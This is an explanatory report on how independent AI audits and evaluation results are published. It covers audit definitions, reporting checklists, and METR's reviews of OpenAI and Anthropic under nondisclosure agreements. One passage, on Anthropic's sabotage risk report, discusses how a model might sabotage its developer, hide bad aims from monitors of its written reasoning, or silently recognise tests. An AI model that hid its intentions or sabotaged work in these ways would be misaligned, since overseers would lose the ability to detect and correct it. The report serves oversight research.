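# Publishing independent AI audit reports and evaluation code

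## What an audit report contains and how much of it can be made public

In an independent AI audit, people from outside an AI company examine its systems and the company itself. These auditors include government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, non-profit organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, private testing firms and university researchers. Some have only the access that any customer has, while others sign a contract with the developer and get early versions of a model, internal documents or interviews with staff. Auditors then report what they found, and part of that may be made public as a paragraph, a summary or a long report, sometimes with the test software. Most customers, insurers and legislators cannot repeat an audit, so they have to judge it by the part they can read.

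### Assessment, evaluation, verification and audit

People in the field use the word "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter definitions. It has nearly fifty authors, some of whom work for METR and Apollo Research. It defines *verification* as confirming that a specific claim is true, for instance that a training run used as much computing power as the company stated. *Evaluation* is broader and covers any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. An *assessment* consists of evaluation, verification or both, and is *third-party* if outsiders carry it out. An *audit* is a systematic, evidence-based assessment in which a qualified party examines a company's records, technology and claims to assure others that the stated information is accurate or that the company meets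 some standard. For audits of the most capable ("frontier") systems, the proposal also requires deep and secure access to non-public information.

Most testing falls short of this. A researcher who sends ten thousand questions to a public chatbot is evaluating it, but does not check the company's claims against a standard or see anything a customer could not. Brundage and colleagues write that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist at the end of 2025. METR, the best-known outside evaluator of dangerous capabilities, has said it did not intend to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. The boundary is not entirely settled, though, because Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of a risk report by the developer Anthropic among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

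### What one engagement produces

When a developer works with an outside evaluator, the audit produces many documents and a lot of data, very little of which is public by default.

| Product | Who normally holds it | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and statement of scope | The company and the evaluator | Which questions the evaluator was free to ask, and whether the company could cut or block the answers |
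| Private report | The company, with a copy at the evaluator | Nothing, unless one side releases it |
| Full report, with method, evidence and reasoning | The company and the evaluator; the public if they agree to release it | Whether the conclusions follow from the evidence |
| Executive summary | Often the public | What the evaluator concluded, though seldom why |
| Paragraph in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model | The public; the developer writes it | That an outside test took place, and the developer's account of the result |
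| Evaluation code: tasks, prompts, the program that lets the model act, and the scorer | The evaluator, or anybody if the test is open | What counts as a success; with access to the model, whether a rerun gives the same score |
| Transcripts: the full record of inputs, outputs and actions | The evaluator, and sometimes the developer whose servers ran the model | Whether the scored successes and failures were real ones |
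| Screenshots | The tester who took them | What a product displayed on one occasion |

Brundage and colleagues report that developers and evaluators almost always negotiate audit contracts privately and case by case, and that regulators and the public rarely see the terms on access and publication. Many of these contracts could contain a right of publication review, which lets the company read a report before release and approve it or cut parts of it. Readers who don't know whether a contract has such a term can't tell whether an omission means the evaluators looked for a problem and found none, or weren't free to write about it.

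Brundage and colleagues want an audit report to cover the scope (including what the auditors left out and why), the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning, recommended fixes and, where confidentiality allows, detailed documentation. The level of assurance shows how much the auditors took on trust. It ranges from audits that depend heavily on information the company supplies to audits that could rule out serious deception by the company, though Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels unfeasible for now.

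Different readers would receive different versions of the report. The company's board, its senior executives and in some cases a regulator would receive the full report. Other employees and relevant government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version, with the most sensitive passages removed. The company could then publish a summary, together with the auditor's attestation that the summary is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over what to remove. The attestation matters because the public cannot compare the summary with the full report and has only the auditor's word that nothing important was left out. Some evaluators now attach a redaction summary statement to their reports to give the same assurance.

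There are legitimate reasons to withhold material. Details of a biological test might help somebody build a weapon, published questions can leak into the training data of future models, and companies have trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues accept such reasons in principle but think they fall far short of explaining the gaps in current reporting.

### Rerunning a test, testing again, and checking the argument

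Someone who doubts a published result can try to reproduce or replicate it, or can examine the argument that leads from the evidence to the conclusion. Each of the three requires different materials, and success at one does not guarantee success at another.

*Reproduction* means running the same test again with the same materials and getting the same result within expected noise. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each of 100 tasks. The number it solves will vary from run to run, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6 tasks. If an evaluator reported 30 successes, a rerun that yields 34 is within expected noise, but a rerun that yields 60 would need another explanation.

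What someone needs to reproduce an evaluation depends on who they are. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a yearly scoring of what AI developers disclose, count an evaluation as externally reproducible only if the developer has released the code and the prompts. Brundage and colleagues think a second auditor with the unredacted report and the same access to the company should be able to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions. A result can therefore be reproducible for an auditor under a confidentiality agreement but not for anyone else. Even public code may not be enough, because the model being tested may change. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators have trouble when providers update models during a test, or switch to weaker or compressed versions without notice when their servers are overloaded.

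*Replication* means testing the same claim with new tasks or new code and reaching the same conclusion. If the claim is that a model can break into poorly defended computer networks, a second team might build its own networks and test the model on them. The team would need the model and a precise statement of the claim, but not the original code. Agreement between the two teams supports the claim more than a rerun would, because a rerun repeats any mistakes the first team built into its tasks or scorer.

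The remaining check is whether the conclusion follows from the evidence shown. A reader can do this without a computer, and the method and reasoning matter more for it than the software. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this check can go wrong. For its report on the model o3, OpenAI took ProtocolQA, a published set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, and made the questions open-ended so that the test would be harder and more realistic. This may well have improved the test, but the new score is not directly comparable with older multiple-choice scores, and a reader could not know that unless OpenAI documented the change. Even when the reasoning is sound, the conclusion may be wrong if the reported numbers are wrong, and this check does not verify them.

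### Audit cards

The "audit card" that Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Audit Cards* is a convenient standard for judging any published audit. They reviewed 25 papers on AI evaluation, interviewed ten experts and drew up a checklist of six kinds of context that a reader needs to interpret a result. Throughout the checklist, they ask evaluators to justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit their limitations. Their definition of an audit is broader than the one above and covers any formal evaluation that an organisation runs, including a developer's tests of its own model.

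Staufer and colleagues compared 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations. They scored each report on each kind of information, giving 2 for comprehensive information, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none.

| Kind of context | Why it changes how a reader takes the result | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor identity: expertise and background | A team without a biologist may overlook a dangerous answer about pathogens | 0.75 |
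| Scope: system version, goal, threats considered | A finding about one version may not hold for the version on sale | 1.25 |
| Methodology: procedure and meaning of scores | A score means little until the reader knows how the test turns a skill into points | 1.15 |
| Resource access: access to the system, time, computing power, money | "We found no problem" counts for less after three days with a chat window than after three months with internal records | 0.35 |
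| Process integrity: selection, payment, contract terms, conflicts of interest | An evaluator who depends on the company has a reason to go easy on it | 0.15 |
| Review mechanisms: independent review, corrections, clear summaries | Mistakes survive if nobody else had a chance to catch them | 1.10 |

Evaluators and developers usually describe what they tested and how, but leave out the conditions they worked under. Only seven of the 20 reports covered access and resources. Only three mentioned how the organisation chose its evaluators, conflicts of interest or contracts, and this information tended to concern the people recruited for human comparison tests rather than the evaluation team. None gave obsolescence criteria, the conditions under which the finding would no longer apply.

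All seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes scored zero on process integrity, and the only three that scored above zero came from the developers Google and Cohere. Most of the 20 are developers' own papers and model cards, where a section on how the company selected its auditor would be a little odd, but the individual scores do not suggest that this mix explains the zeros. The scale is coarse and the sample is small. The scale also measures only how thorough the reporting is, so a report would earn full marks for review if its authors openly stated and justified that nobody had reviewed their work.

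Part of the explanation may be that hardly anybody asks for this information. Staufer and colleagues also reviewed 21 laws, norms and company policies, and found that only eight called for disclosure about the integrity of the process and only two about the auditors' access and resources. Their interviewees mentioned lack of time, and a belief among evaluators that good technical detail is enough to prove the work's quality. Staufer and colleagues concede that filling in such a card takes effort from evaluators who are already short of time, and that nobody can easily verify what they write in it.

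### STREAM and the International Network's guidance

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues drew up in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, academia and civil society, has a narrower target. It applies to the published reports that accompany new models, and in its first version only to benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its criteria are correspondingly specific:

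- **Relevance to a threat.** The report should explain which danger the test bears on and which scores would establish or exclude it, and give a sample question with a response.
- **Construction and grading.** The reader should learn the number and type of questions, how the developers set the marking criteria and who or what did the marking. For human graders the report should state how far they agreed with one another; for an automated grader, whether anybody compared it with humans or with other automated graders.
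- **Elicitation**, meaning the effort to get the model to show what it can do. This includes the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the techniques used.
- **Performance.** Average or maximum scores need a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs and results under alternative conditions.
- **Baseline.** The report should describe the people whose scores serve as a comparison, or explain why there are none.
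- **Interpretation.** Here the authors want an overall conclusion tied to the evidence, a statement of what would have falsified it, predictions about near-term performance, the time allowed for studying results before release, and any notable disagreement over what they mean.

Where a detail is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the public report. They stress that STREAM grades only the reporting, not the quality of the test or of the risk judgement. A developer could meet every criterion with a poor test, though readers could then see the test's weaknesses more easily.

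The third list comes from *Best Practice*, dated July 2026, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an intergovernmental body of nine countries and the European Union that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. *Best Practice* is guidance for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, mostly of capabilities. It has no chapter on reporting, and its advice on what to write down is scattered through instructions on how to choose, run and debug a test.

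Evaluators should record which company served the model, because the same model may have materially different capabilities depending on the provider. They should also record the settings that control randomness, though outputs vary even with the usual randomness control at zero, for instance because of how a provider groups requests. The International Network is most emphatic that evaluators who try out different prompts should do so on one part of the questions, typically 70 to 80 per cent, and report results only from questions they did not look at while tuning. Otherwise they risk fitting the prompts to the questions that produce the final score. They should also keep the exact version of the code and full logs of both the tested model and any model that grades the answers.

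All three lists call for the exact model version and a statement of whether safeguards were on, since a model that looks harmless with its safeguards active may prove dangerous once somebody finds a way around them. The lists differ in what else they call for. Suppose a system card reads, "An external evaluator found that the model performs below expert level on virology questions." A reader using STREAM would ask who the experts were, how many times the evaluator ran the test, and what score would have led to the opposite conclusion. A reader using the International Network's guidance would ask about the logs, the provider, and the version of the code. A reader using an audit card would ask who picked the evaluator, who paid, how many days the work took, and whether anybody outside reviewed it.

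None of the lists can replace the others. The STREAM checklist has no criterion on payment or conflicts of interest. Staufer and colleagues leave the technical details of each kind of test to other literature. The International Network's guidance does not cover the interpretation of results. More important for publication, the Network mostly tells evaluators to document and retain information rather than release it, so an evaluator could follow the guidance fully and still publish only two pages. The Network does expect the report itself to include some items, among them the objective, the amount of reasoning the model could use, the statistical uncertainty and any sign in the model's output that it recognised a test.

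### Whether reporting has got worse

Brundage and colleagues describe public reporting on third-party audits as inconsistent between developers and within the same developer, and add that by some analyses its quality has declined. The two studies they cite for this both found a decline, but not necessarily in audit reporting.

One of the two, the transparency index by Wan and colleagues, scored 13 companies against 100 indicators. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. However, 55 of the 2025 indicators were new, 36 were modified versions of older ones and only nine stayed the same, and the researchers deliberately made several of them stricter. Fourteen companies submitted reports for the 2024 edition but only seven did for 2025, and the researchers collected the information on the other six themselves. Scores also fell for individual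 companies, by 37 points for Mistral, 29 for Meta, 14 for OpenAI, six for Google, five for Anthropic and two for Amazon, but those drops also reflect the harder questions. The clearest evidence that disclosure has declined is a case such as AI21 Labs, which disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Most of the index concerns matters like training data and product use, and only a handful of indicators deal with outside evaluators or with whether others can reproduce a test.

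The other study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), covers 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. It grades the detail on seven topics, such as bias, privacy and environmental cost, from 0 to 3. Developers' average score on environmental cost fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. Their average on bias fell from 1.5 to 0.23 between the third quarters of 2022 and 2024, then rose to 1.09 a year later. Some of these quarters contain only a few models, so the individual figures vary widely, but the fall on environmental cost is hard to dismiss. One interviewee from a for-profit developer explained that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies did not want to look bad.

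Reuel and colleagues also found that third-party evaluations were far more detailed than developers' own, with average scores of 2.64 and 0.77. The way they selected studies probably explains part of that gap. They found the third-party studies by searching for the topics they were going to grade and, apart from leaderboards, included mainly peer-reviewed papers, whereas a developer's report scored zero on any topic it left out. They also excluded the cooperative evaluation reports of the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, because those cover subjects such as biosecurity. The 2.64 is therefore a score for academic work on social impacts, and it does not show that evaluators given privileged access by a company publish comparably detailed reports.

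The evidence for a decline concerns what developers disclose about themselves. None of these studies measured a trend in audit reports proper. Staufer and colleagues' survey of 20 reports comes closest, but it was not designed to track change over time. The studies are also less independent of the claim than they appear from the citations, since Rishi Bommasani is an author of the index, Anka Reuel led the social-impact study, and both co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*.

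The charge of inconsistency is better supported, because anyone can check it against the system cards. Brundage and colleagues found that developers often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail on method. In other cases, the developer names the evaluator, or the evaluator publishes a fuller account. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind often referred to third-party assessment without naming the assessors, and outsiders typically could not tell whether those assessors were allowed to discuss their work.

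## Reviews written under nondisclosure agreements: METR on OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

Before a developer shows confidential material to an outside evaluator, it usually wants a nondisclosure agreement, which may include a right to review the evaluator's report before publication. The developer mainly wants to protect its secrets, but depending on the wording, the agreement may also let it edit or block the report. METR generally tells readers which of these rights the company had and how the company used them. METR's reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic from October 2025 to November 2026 are therefore useful for seeing how much an outsider can learn from a report that the assessed company could have changed.

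### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b

gpt-oss-120b is a language model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) OpenAI released for anybody to download. Nobody can recall such a model, and a malicious user can train it further to remove its refusals and add dangerous skills. OpenAI tried this itself before the release and called the procedure malicious fine-tuning. It wanted to know whether the model could reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, as defined by its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. METR reviewed the design of these experiments and published its review in October 2025.

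METR describes the review's scope as intentionally narrow. OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it concerned additional tests or better ways to draw out dangerous capabilities, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and was feasible within 14 business days with data that OpenAI could obtain. The reviewers received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial on another model, o4-mini, then questioned OpenAI's researchers. They did not assess the model's overall capabilities or consider whether OpenAI should release the weights, so the review is not METR's approval of the release.

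METR made 17 recommendations and classed six of them as urgent. OpenAI stated in the model card that it had adopted nine. METR also published its own tally:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count | Urgent ones implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out capabilities | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 | none were urgent |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |

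These figures add up to eight, one fewer than OpenAI's nine. The difference may be the urgent recommendation that METR considered only partially addressed, though METR does not explain the discrepancy.

Some of the adopted recommendations improved the tests. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on every biology test except ProtocolQA, one of four, which asks questions about laboratory protocols. Whether a model counted as High therefore seemed to depend heavily on ProtocolQA, so METR asked for further checks of it. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. OpenAI also added protocols with deliberate errors to the fine-tuning data to make the training more like the test.

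OpenAI was less forthcoming about what "High" means. METR had asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process that includes test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any particular score should have crossed a threshold. As a compromise, METR suggests that companies give concrete thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before each evaluation that uses them.

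The nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its post to OpenAI for review and approval. METR states that the review did not change its conclusions but led to one material edit, which also concerned the thresholds. Its draft had mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and the earlier version the reviewers had seen. OpenAI considers the content of unreleased drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the passage. METR did so and reported the removal in a footnote.

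The footnote shows that the paper changed between draft and publication in some way that METR thought relevant to the thresholds, but not whether OpenAI had dropped a criterion, added one or merely reworded something. Without the footnote, readers would have taken METR's account of the thresholds as complete, and a journalist or legislator would not have known there was a draft to ask about. The disclosure also depended to some extent on OpenAI's goodwill, since OpenAI had to approve the whole post and could presumably have objected to the footnote. METR might then have had to choose between dropping the footnote and not publishing.

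### Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage

METR had much more information when it reviewed a report that Anthropic wrote in the summer of 2025. Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It defined sabotage as autonomous actions that go against the developer's intentions and contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It based its argument on three claims about Opus 4: the model is unreliable at long and complex tasks, cannot reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

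METR agreed that the risk was low. It published its executive summary on the web and the full review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), as a PDF. The summary gives METR's verdict, its main disagreement with Anthropic, and its judgement that the cuts to the public report were justified on balance and accurately marked. Only the PDF describes in any detail how much METR had to take on trust.

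Anthropic had cut details of how it filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far some internal research had progressed. Readers cannot see this material, but METR could vouch for the cuts because it had both versions of the report. The check went roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted draft along with the proposed cuts and replacement text, so METR could compare the two and see what was missing.
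2. METR checked that the public version marked every cut in the place where it occurred. This assures readers that the unmarked passages have not lost anything.
3. METR compared the cuts with the reasons Anthropic had given in public, which were to prevent misuse and to protect commercially sensitive information. It agreed that all the cut material fell under one or the other.
4. It weighed Anthropic's interests against the public's, and judged that disclosing the material would in each case have brought only a marginal benefit to transparency or safety, or even done harm.
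5. It asked whether its own conclusions depended on anything in the cuts. Two items mattered: an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR asked Anthropic to summarise this information, and the final report at least tells readers that METR received it.

The check establishes how the public version relates to the private one, but METR relied far more on Anthropic to determine whether the private version was true. It drew up an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions behind its assessment, including that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant capability, and that METR knew of every special tool or setting that improved performance. Anthropic responded to the checklist, but METR could publish only the questions. METR then asked to interview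 employees who had not seen the company's answers, and Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one employee, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the answers. METR could not directly verify the computing estimates, and on whistleblowing it relied on Anthropic's statement that nobody had reported a relevant breach of the company's safety policy.

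In one of its answers, Anthropic said that it put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Training that penalises bad intentions in that text may teach the model to leave them out rather than give them up, and people who monitor the text would then miss them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The error seems to have been honest, but METR acknowledged when it published the review that its practices would not be robust against a developer that set out to game them.

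METR's main disagreement with Anthropic concerned the same written reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could hardly carry out a complex deception without reasoning about it in writing. METR replied that hiding bad aims might be simple enough for the model to do more or less by instinct, especially after training pressure of this kind. It added that Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests without mentioning them, which would weaken the evidence from the alignment tests that Anthropic relied on heavily. METR also objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of future models. It rated all these issues as significant but not enough to overturn the conclusion, mainly because it considered Opus 4 too limited to do much damage. Readers can assess these objections themselves because they depend more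 on Anthropic's reasoning than on secret data.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists three significant and nine minor ones. Anthropic had dealt with many of METR's points in the meantime, but the public sees little of what METR first found wrong. Anthropic reviewed METR's text under a mutual nondisclosure agreement and made no changes. METR says the two sides informally understood that this step was meant to prevent leaks, and that Anthropic would not be approving conclusions about risk.

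### What a comparison of two versions misses

METR reviewed several more of Anthropic's reports in 2026, separately from a joint exercise with several developers that led to its Frontier Risk Report. In March, METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the original version from February 11 and one of the revision from March 3, with an appendix on how the reviews differed.

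It did the same in May for the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In the review of the original, METR (2026) states that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse response options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The nondisclosure agreement evidently did not stop METR from publishing these criticisms. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

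The February report also showed a gap in the method, since a reviewer who compares two versions of a report can find only text that was removed, not evidence that was never included. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. The report nevertheless depended substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, such as internal tests of AI research skills, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the full survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this out. When a company never puts its evidence into the report, a statement that the reviewer found no improper redactions will be true but not very informative.

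The terms of publication review also varied, even between reviews of the same company a few weeks apart. For a short assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text, which appeared in the system card. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it redacted nothing. They called the review relatively lightweight because it drew solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August 2026 Risk Report. They expected different terms in future.

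In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. This time Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

| Review | What the company could do to the text | What METR disclosed about it |
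|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, October 2025 | Review and approve it | One material edit, with its subject and the reason |
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Review it, by informal understanding only to prevent leaks | No changes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Review and edit it | METR signed off on the final text |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 | Veto it or redact any part | No redactions, minor changes, same conclusions |
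| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic did not use its broad veto right in October, but it used its narrower right in November extensively. The contract terms alone would therefore have been a poor guide to how much was missing, and METR's account of what the company did is more useful.

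### The November 2026 assessment

METR's November assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

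METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Scores on this version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analytical choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it.

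On the same day, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which reviewed what Anthropic had told the public about this subject in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The August report had a public and a private version, and METR had read both. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading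 indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Nothing in the public version was necessarily false, but it was more confident than the private one, which nobody without access to both could have known.

The November assessment was redacted much more heavily than the pilot report. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

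Anthropic had explained its general approach three weeks earlier in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would give evaluators deep access and let them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. In November the public received the conclusions but only the less informative part of the evidence. The stated reason is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research would interest competitors, and people who worry about the pace of AI would also not want them to spread. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed. Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's rationale without endorsing it, whereas METR had defended the cuts to the pilot report.

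### How much weight the conclusion can bear

METR's conclusions depend on the hidden evidence to different degrees. Most of the evidence for a speed-up in benchmark scores is public, including scores of models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could still argue from the released models alone for a single jump with an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the internal models make this hard to maintain. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that Anthropic's benchmark progress has sped up, though by an uncertain amount. It gives much less support to the figure of 80 per cent, which is METR's own guess. It also gives much less support to METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck stands in the way of further acceleration, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

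To accept the parts that rest on hidden evidence, a reader has to believe that METR described the evidence honestly, that Anthropic supplied accurate data, and that METR interpreted the data correctly. There are decent grounds for believing that METR was honest. It published an unwelcome finding about the August report, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed a conflict of interest: one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Readers have little basis for judging whether the data is accurate, because nearly all of it came from Anthropic. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, so METR made no finding on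 that question.

The redactions are most harmful where the evidence needs interpretation. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had multiple plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. According to Brinsa, METR's team was not unanimous about the factor of two, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. If the hidden evidence had been a single clear measurement, readers would have needed to trust little more than METR's honesty. With evidence this ambiguous, other competent researchers might reach a noticeably different number from the same material. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with METR's remarks on ambiguity, and it should not persuade anyone who did not already trust METR's judgement.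 METR itself thinks the public has to rely on that judgement more than would be ideal.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes a more general objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. A short opinion from a financial auditor carries weight partly because the profession has long agreed on what auditors should look for. AI evaluators are still working this out, and other researchers can correct their methods only if they see the evidence.

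One remedy would be to show the full report in confidence to an outside body that is not a competitor. The business committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment in November 2026. On December 4, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf, saying that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She also accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, recognising the case against publication but arguing that it did not rule out confidential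 disclosure to a parliamentary committee. The reply asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

Byrne has the stronger argument. Anthropic's stated reason concerns rival developers, so giving the report to a committee that keeps it confidential would mainly risk a leak. The request also resembles the proposal by Brundage and colleagues that relevant government bodies should see a fuller version than the public does. Legislators would struggle to judge estimates of algorithmic progress without expert help, but the committee could at least have a second set of experts review them.

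### Whether companies act on published findings

OpenAI reran its tests after METR asked questions, and Anthropic revised its sabotage report. Both companies made these changes during private exchanges before publication, and the changes were to tests and documents rather than to the models. It is less clear how a company responds once a finding about its model is public.

The broadest evidence on this comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classified 211 of these as adverse empirical findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the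 developers' own safety frameworks. They then looked for public signs that anyone had responded.

Of the 179 findings that met the researchers' criteria for significant risk, 154 (86 per cent) had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The researchers documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

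The 86 per cent figure counts a company as not having responded if it fixes a fault quietly or announces the fix without crediting the evaluator, so it does not show that companies ignored 86 per cent of the problems. Companies have reasons to do this, since a public acknowledgement draws attention to the fault, and a nondisclosure agreement may keep the evaluator from describing the fix. The definition also seems to exclude most of what METR achieved with OpenAI, because recommendations about the design of a test are not empirical findings about a model. On the other hand, even when a company credits an evaluation for a mitigation, this does not prove that the evaluation caused it, because the company may have been planning the change anyway.

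The count is therefore much better evidence of how seldom outsiders can confirm that companies have acted than of how often companies act. Casper and his co-authors compare this with the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and conclude that AI needs formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. If companies had to respond publicly to each significant finding, even just to reject it with reasons, a later study could tell the faults they fixed from those they ignored.

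## The Frontier Risk Report of 2026: private reports first, then a public one

The public can learn little about the rest of the industry from a review of one company's documents, and by late 2025 METR was planning broader assessments. According to its *Progress Report* (2025) for that autumn, METR would assess each developer periodically, as a company rather than one model at a time, and combine the results into public reports on the industry's near-term risk of losing control of its AI. METR began a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February 2026 and published the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on May 19.

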